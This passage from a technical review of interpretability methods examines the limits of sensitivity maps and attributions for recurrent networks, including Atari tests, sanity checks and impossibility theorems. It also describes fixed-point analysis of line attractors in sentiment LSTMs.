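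### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers conclude from sensitivity maps. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers. Only 3 of these claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of those 3 were among the 21 claims based on gradient maps.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind with a version of the Atari games that let them change the state of the game, for example by moving an object. In Breakout, maps often highlight a gap that the agent has opened in the wall of bricks, which suggests that it has learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the gap sideways, the bright area did not simply move with it. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often bright. Altering the score in four ways made the agent play worse to varying degrees, but the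 brightness of the score hardly changed. Across these changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27. Finally, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

The figures are for maps that mask whole objects. Atrey and colleagues found similar patterns with gradient maps and blur maps, and they conclude that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them.

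Their results are evidence against the interpretations more than against the maps. For example, an agent might have learned to aim only at gaps on the right side of the wall. A map that changes when the gap moves to the left would then be accurate, and the general claim that the agent aims at gaps would be wrong. Similarly, a map shows how strongly the next action depends on the displayed score, while the reward depends on hundreds of later actions.

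These agents had no recurrent layer, and so no hidden state to hold fixed. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated changes to the game to work less well with recurrent agents, because they can memorise. If the gap in the wall suddenly moves, an LSTM's hidden state still encodes the old gap, and its response may reflect the mismatch more than the new position. Replaying the game from the start with the gap in its new place avoids this mismatch, but it changes the whole trajectory, so it measures something different from a map that keeps the hidden state fixed.

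### Later results and a comparison of the methods

More recent tests only partly confirm the ranking from the LSTM experiments. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same order on Mamba in 2024, but their tests relied on deleting inputs. When Jang and colleagues tested a GRU in 2025, the order depended on how they deleted inputs. Neither group repeated the arithmetic or verb tests on LSTMs, so their results do not settle whether the older ranking holds for recurrent networks in general.

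The table compares the methods for a sequence with $T$ inputs. A "pass" runs through the whole sequence once, forwards or backwards.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a very small change | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Almost zero for an input stored in a saturated unit; a norm also hides the sign |
| Gradient times input | Linear prediction of the effect of setting an input to zero | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Same failure with saturated units; always zero for an input of zero |
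| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies | About 50 forward and backward passes | Noise builds up in the hidden state |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a baseline | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes, often more for LSTMs | Depends on the baseline; can miss a short, steep part of the path |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | Share of the output passed back through the network | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Misses inputs that act only through a gate |
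| Contextual decomposition | Part of the output that comes from a word or phrase alone | 1 forward pass per word or phrase | Unreliable on subtraction; leaves out how later words change the memory |
| Occlusion | Effect of replacing one input | $T + 1$ forward passes | Misses redundant inputs; the altered sequence may be unfamiliar |
| Shapley values | Average effect of an input over all orders of adding the inputs | $2^T$ forward passes, or a sample of them | Many of the combinations are unfamiliar to the network |
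| LIMSSE | Average effect of a word within short snippets | 3,000 short forward passes | Misses links longer than a snippet |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | Change in another method's map when inputs are set to zero | From one map per time step and per feature up to more than one per cell | Zero everywhere for the gradient of a linear network |

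## What input scores leave open about the network's computation

A sensitivity map still has limits when its derivatives are exact and the reader cares only about small changes to the input. Two networks can make identical predictions and have different maps. They can also store different information in their hidden states even though their maps are identical.

### Different maps from identical predictions

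A classifier with several classes usually converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can be any function $g(x)$ of the input. The derivative of each class score then becomes

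$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_t}$$

while every probability stays the same for every input. With a suitable $g$, the map of a class score can have any pattern at all.

Adding one hidden unit to a recurrent network can change its sensitivity maps without changing its predictions. Suppose an LSTM sorts reviews into three classes, and we add a unit that counts commas and connect it to all three class scores with the same large weight. The maps for all three classes now highlight the commas, but the predictions stay the same because the unit changes every score by the same amount.

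Other methods have the same problem when applied to a class score. Occlusion scores change by $g(x)$ minus its value after the replacement, and integrated gradients change by the integrated gradients of $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the class score.

Ordinary training preserves the part that all class scores share. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $S_k$ is $P_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and these derivatives sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the output weights across classes at its random starting value, so the shared part of the scores is a random combination of the entries of the final hidden state. A backward pass from the average class score shows how much this part contributes to a map.

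Other choices of target avoid the problem, but some of them have a different weakness:

| Target | Does adding $g$ change the map? | Does the map fade when the network is confident? |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | Yes | No |
| Probability, log-probability or loss | No | Yes |
| Difference between two class scores | No | No |
| Log-odds of one class against all others | No | No |

Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can dominate the small loss gradients of a confident network. Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids this problem and suits questions such as why the network chose "very negative" over "negative". A two-class network with a single sigmoid output doesn't have this problem because its score is already the log-odds.

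Even for these targets, the map is unique only if the predictions match exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but each derivative can change by up to 10. Two networks with almost the same predictions can therefore have very different maps.

Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible explanation for why the maps of ordinary networks usually look sensible. They suggest that a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, and that its gradient mostly reflects this. They trained one image classifier to make the implied measure more accurate and another to make it less accurate. Then they used the maps from these two networks and an ordinary classifier to choose the least relevant pixels, and deleted those pixels from the ordinary classifier's input.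 The ordinary classifier kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the first network's map than when they were chosen using its own. This supports their suggestion, but only for images, and they leave open why ordinary training would produce such a measure.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by randomising the weights from the output layer downwards, and also one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

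They ran the tests on classifiers for photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The methods fell into three groups:

- The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer.
- Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through ReLU units, gave almost the same map however many layers had random weights.
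- Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signs of the scores lost their relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map of a bird photograph.

The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input, so a background of zeros scores zero whatever the weights are. The same would happen with a medical record that is mostly zeros. A trained network and a random one would both produce nonzero scores only at the few nonzero entries, and a reader could mistake this shared pattern for something the trained network had learned.

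A map that passes the tests can still be misleading, even if it depends strongly on the weights. A failure is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. On that evidence, the tests give no reason to prefer one of these methods to the other.

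None of the networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested was recurrent, and their randomisation test would need some changes to work on one that was. All the layers of an unrolled network share their weights, so they cannot be randomised one at a time. A larger problem is that influence fades with distance, so even an untrained network can favour recent inputs, as the GRUs of Kholodniak and Prokhorov did. If the trained network does too, the two networks' maps rank the time steps in nearly the same order, and the gradient seems to fail the test even though it depends on the weights. Comparing only the features within each time step would avoid this.

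### What attributions cannot guarantee about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear cannot guarantee better predictions than random guessing. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each take one input, the attribution of an input depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that includes KernelSHAP, are both complete and linear.

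The theorem concerns how the output behaves while one input moves up or down by at most $\delta$, for example whether it rises or falls. It has two assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside this range. A baseline of zero meets this condition for almost any input that is not itself close to zero.
- The class of possible networks is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

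Now take any rule that looks only at the attributions and decides whether the output rises or falls. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks whose output falls, that the rule gives the right answer. Its sensitivity is the same for networks whose output rises. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

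This is because a complete method's attributions depend on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. We can make any two local behaviours receive the same attribution by changing the network only outside the range. For example, on inputs 2, 0 and 0 with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign 0.872 to $x_1$ for both the earlier latch and a linear network whose output is $0.436\,x_1$. But lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 reduces the latch's output by only 0.032, compared with 0.436 for the linear network. Occlusion, which the theorem does not cover, also fails to distinguish the two networks, since replacing $x_1$ with zero gives a score of 0.872 in both.

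The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are useless for a typical network. It also relies on piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent exactly but LSTMs can only approximate. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attributions predicted which way the output changed, or whether it was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient was sometimes much better on the tabular data, but it was also close to guessing on the images. The experiments did not include recurrent networks.

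For a small enough change, the plain gradient gives the right answer, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can fail even then. How small the change has to be depends on the network. In a chaotic recurrent network, it may have to be smaller than any change of practical interest.

They respond to the theorem by stating the question precisely and then running the network on changed inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether any change of up to 5% in an input can move the output by 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five randomly chosen values. For ten inputs that can change together, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to have a chance above 90%.

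Recurrent networks whose output changes steeply with their input need more runs. In the latch with 20 steps, the output can change about 2,200 times as fast as the first input. For the same 1% effect, the formula requires almost 13,000 runs for a 90% chance, even for that one input. These run counts are for the least favourable network, and a search that starts near a known boundary could need far fewer.

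Scoring groups of inputs is another way to narrow the question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that scoring whole groups can succeed. For text, a group could be a phrase like "not good".

### What the network stored

An input's derivative combines everything that happens between that input and the output into one number per entry. The calculation uses the hidden states, but the map does not show what they contain. Suppose two networks rate a review by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. One keeps the two counts in separate hidden units and subtracts them at the end. The other stores only the difference, in a single unit. Both networks have the same derivative for every input, so their maps are identical.

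The networks nevertheless store different information. After ten positive and ten negative words, the first network's state is (10, 10), while the second's is 0, the same as after a review with no opinion words. Only the first network's state also gives the number of opinion words in the review.

Even when two networks store the same information, they can store it in different units. In a linear network, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ with output $C h_t$, we can mix the entries of the hidden state with any invertible matrix $M$:

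$$A' = MAM^{-1}, \qquad B' = MB, \qquad C' = CM^{-1}$$

The derivative for an input $k$ steps before the end is then

$$C'(A')^k B' = CA^kB$$

which is the same as before. A memory that sat in one unit may now be spread over a hundred.

The backward pass also computes $\partial S/\partial h_t$, which shows how the target score responds to each hidden unit at step $t$. This gradient is a better guide to where the score is sensitive, but it does not show what the units have stored.

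### The same Jacobians at fixed points

Fixed-point analysis uses the same Jacobians to study the memory itself. A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays constant. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed the method for trained recurrent networks. It has four steps:

1. Choose a constant input, such as zero, and write the network's update as $F(h, x)$.
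2. Start from many hidden states and adjust each one to minimise $q(h) = \tfrac12\|F(h,x) - h\|^2$. States where $q$ is almost zero are fixed points or slow points, where the state hardly moves.
3. Compute the Jacobian $\partial F/\partial h$ at each of these points.
4. Use its eigenvalues to find the directions in which disturbances shrink, grow or persist.

For the latch with zero input, this method finds both attractors and the boundary point between them. The Jacobian is 0.39 at the attractors, so disturbances shrink, and 1.5 at the boundary, so they grow. A sensitivity map shows none of these points. The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), applies the method to larger networks that store three bits, generate sine waves or compute a moving average of two points.

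In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied how recurrent networks classify reviews by sentiment. They trained Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a related gated design on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states. When the researchers stopped the input, the hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

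They then located about 500 fixed points, which lay close to a single curve. Moving along this curve changed the predicted sentiment. Positive words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end, negative words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The state largely stayed where each word left it, so its position could hold a running total. A line of stable states that works this way is called a line attractor.

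The eigenvectors of the Jacobian show how the memory works. Near a fixed point, a word $x_t$ that appears $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}}x_t\big)$$

where $J^{\text{inp}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input. The factor in brackets measures how much of the word enters memory $a$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ sets how much remains after each step. The vector $r_a$ is the direction in the hidden state that holds it. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest memory had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two of about 100. Over an average review of 175 words, the slowest keeps about 84% of its content and the next two about 17%. The slowest memory's direction, $r_1$, ran along the line of fixed points.

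The formula also suggests why a plain sensitivity map can fail on such a network. If the output is $w^\top h_T$, the derivative for the same word is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(w^\top r_a)\;\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}}$$

which does not contain the word itself. When the slowest memory dominates and its eigenvalue is close to 1, "the" and "delicious" have almost the same derivative, so the map is nearly uniform. Multiplying the derivative by the word vector separates them. A real LSTM departs from this approximation because its Jacobians vary from word to word, but the argument may help explain why gradient times input did so much better than the plain gradient in the tests of Poerner and colleagues.

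### How far the fixed-point account reaches

The linear approximation works well for one step but not for a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an error of about 10% per step in the predicted hidden state. The errors accumulate, and a fully linearised version of the LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear network trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the linearised version's poor accuracy came from the approximation rather than from a limit on what linear networks can do.

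Counting positive and negative words also ignores their order, so the line attractor alone cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". How much the networks gained from word order depends on the data. On the Yelp reviews, the gated networks were 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that ignored order, but on the IMDB film reviews, that classifier was more accurate than all the recurrent networks.

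A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined word order in a GRU trained on an artificial task where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. Alongside the line attractor, it found faster-fading memories for these two words. A sensitivity map can show that "not" changes the derivative with respect to a later word, but the fading memories show how the network keeps track of the negation between the two words.

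The method also works best when the input stays constant for a while. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* studies tasks divided into periods of constant input. Text has no such periods because every word changes the update. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used zero input instead, and got the same results with the average word vector, which was almost zero.

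*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, an October 2026 preprint, deals with changing inputs by recalculating the fixed point at every step. It studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. The fixed point moves as the internal input changes, and the hidden state follows one step behind. It can follow this closely only if disturbances fade quickly. Disturbances along a line attractor persist for hundreds of steps, so this description would not fit the sentiment networks.

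Later work has applied the method to tasks with more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the attractors for $N$ classes form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, so two classes give a line and three give a triangle. This matches the softmax function, which depends only on the $N-1$ independent differences between the scores.

The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task tend to have the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. There are exceptions, such as the unstable oscillation in an Elman network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews.

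A similar arrangement does not always result from training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* finds that untrained Continuous Thought Machines already have stable fixed points, so their stability is not evidence of what a network has learned. As with sensitivity maps, comparing a trained network with one that has random weights helps separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Maheswaranathan and colleagues made this comparison for hidden states and found that they spread over many more dimensions in untrained networks than in trained ones.
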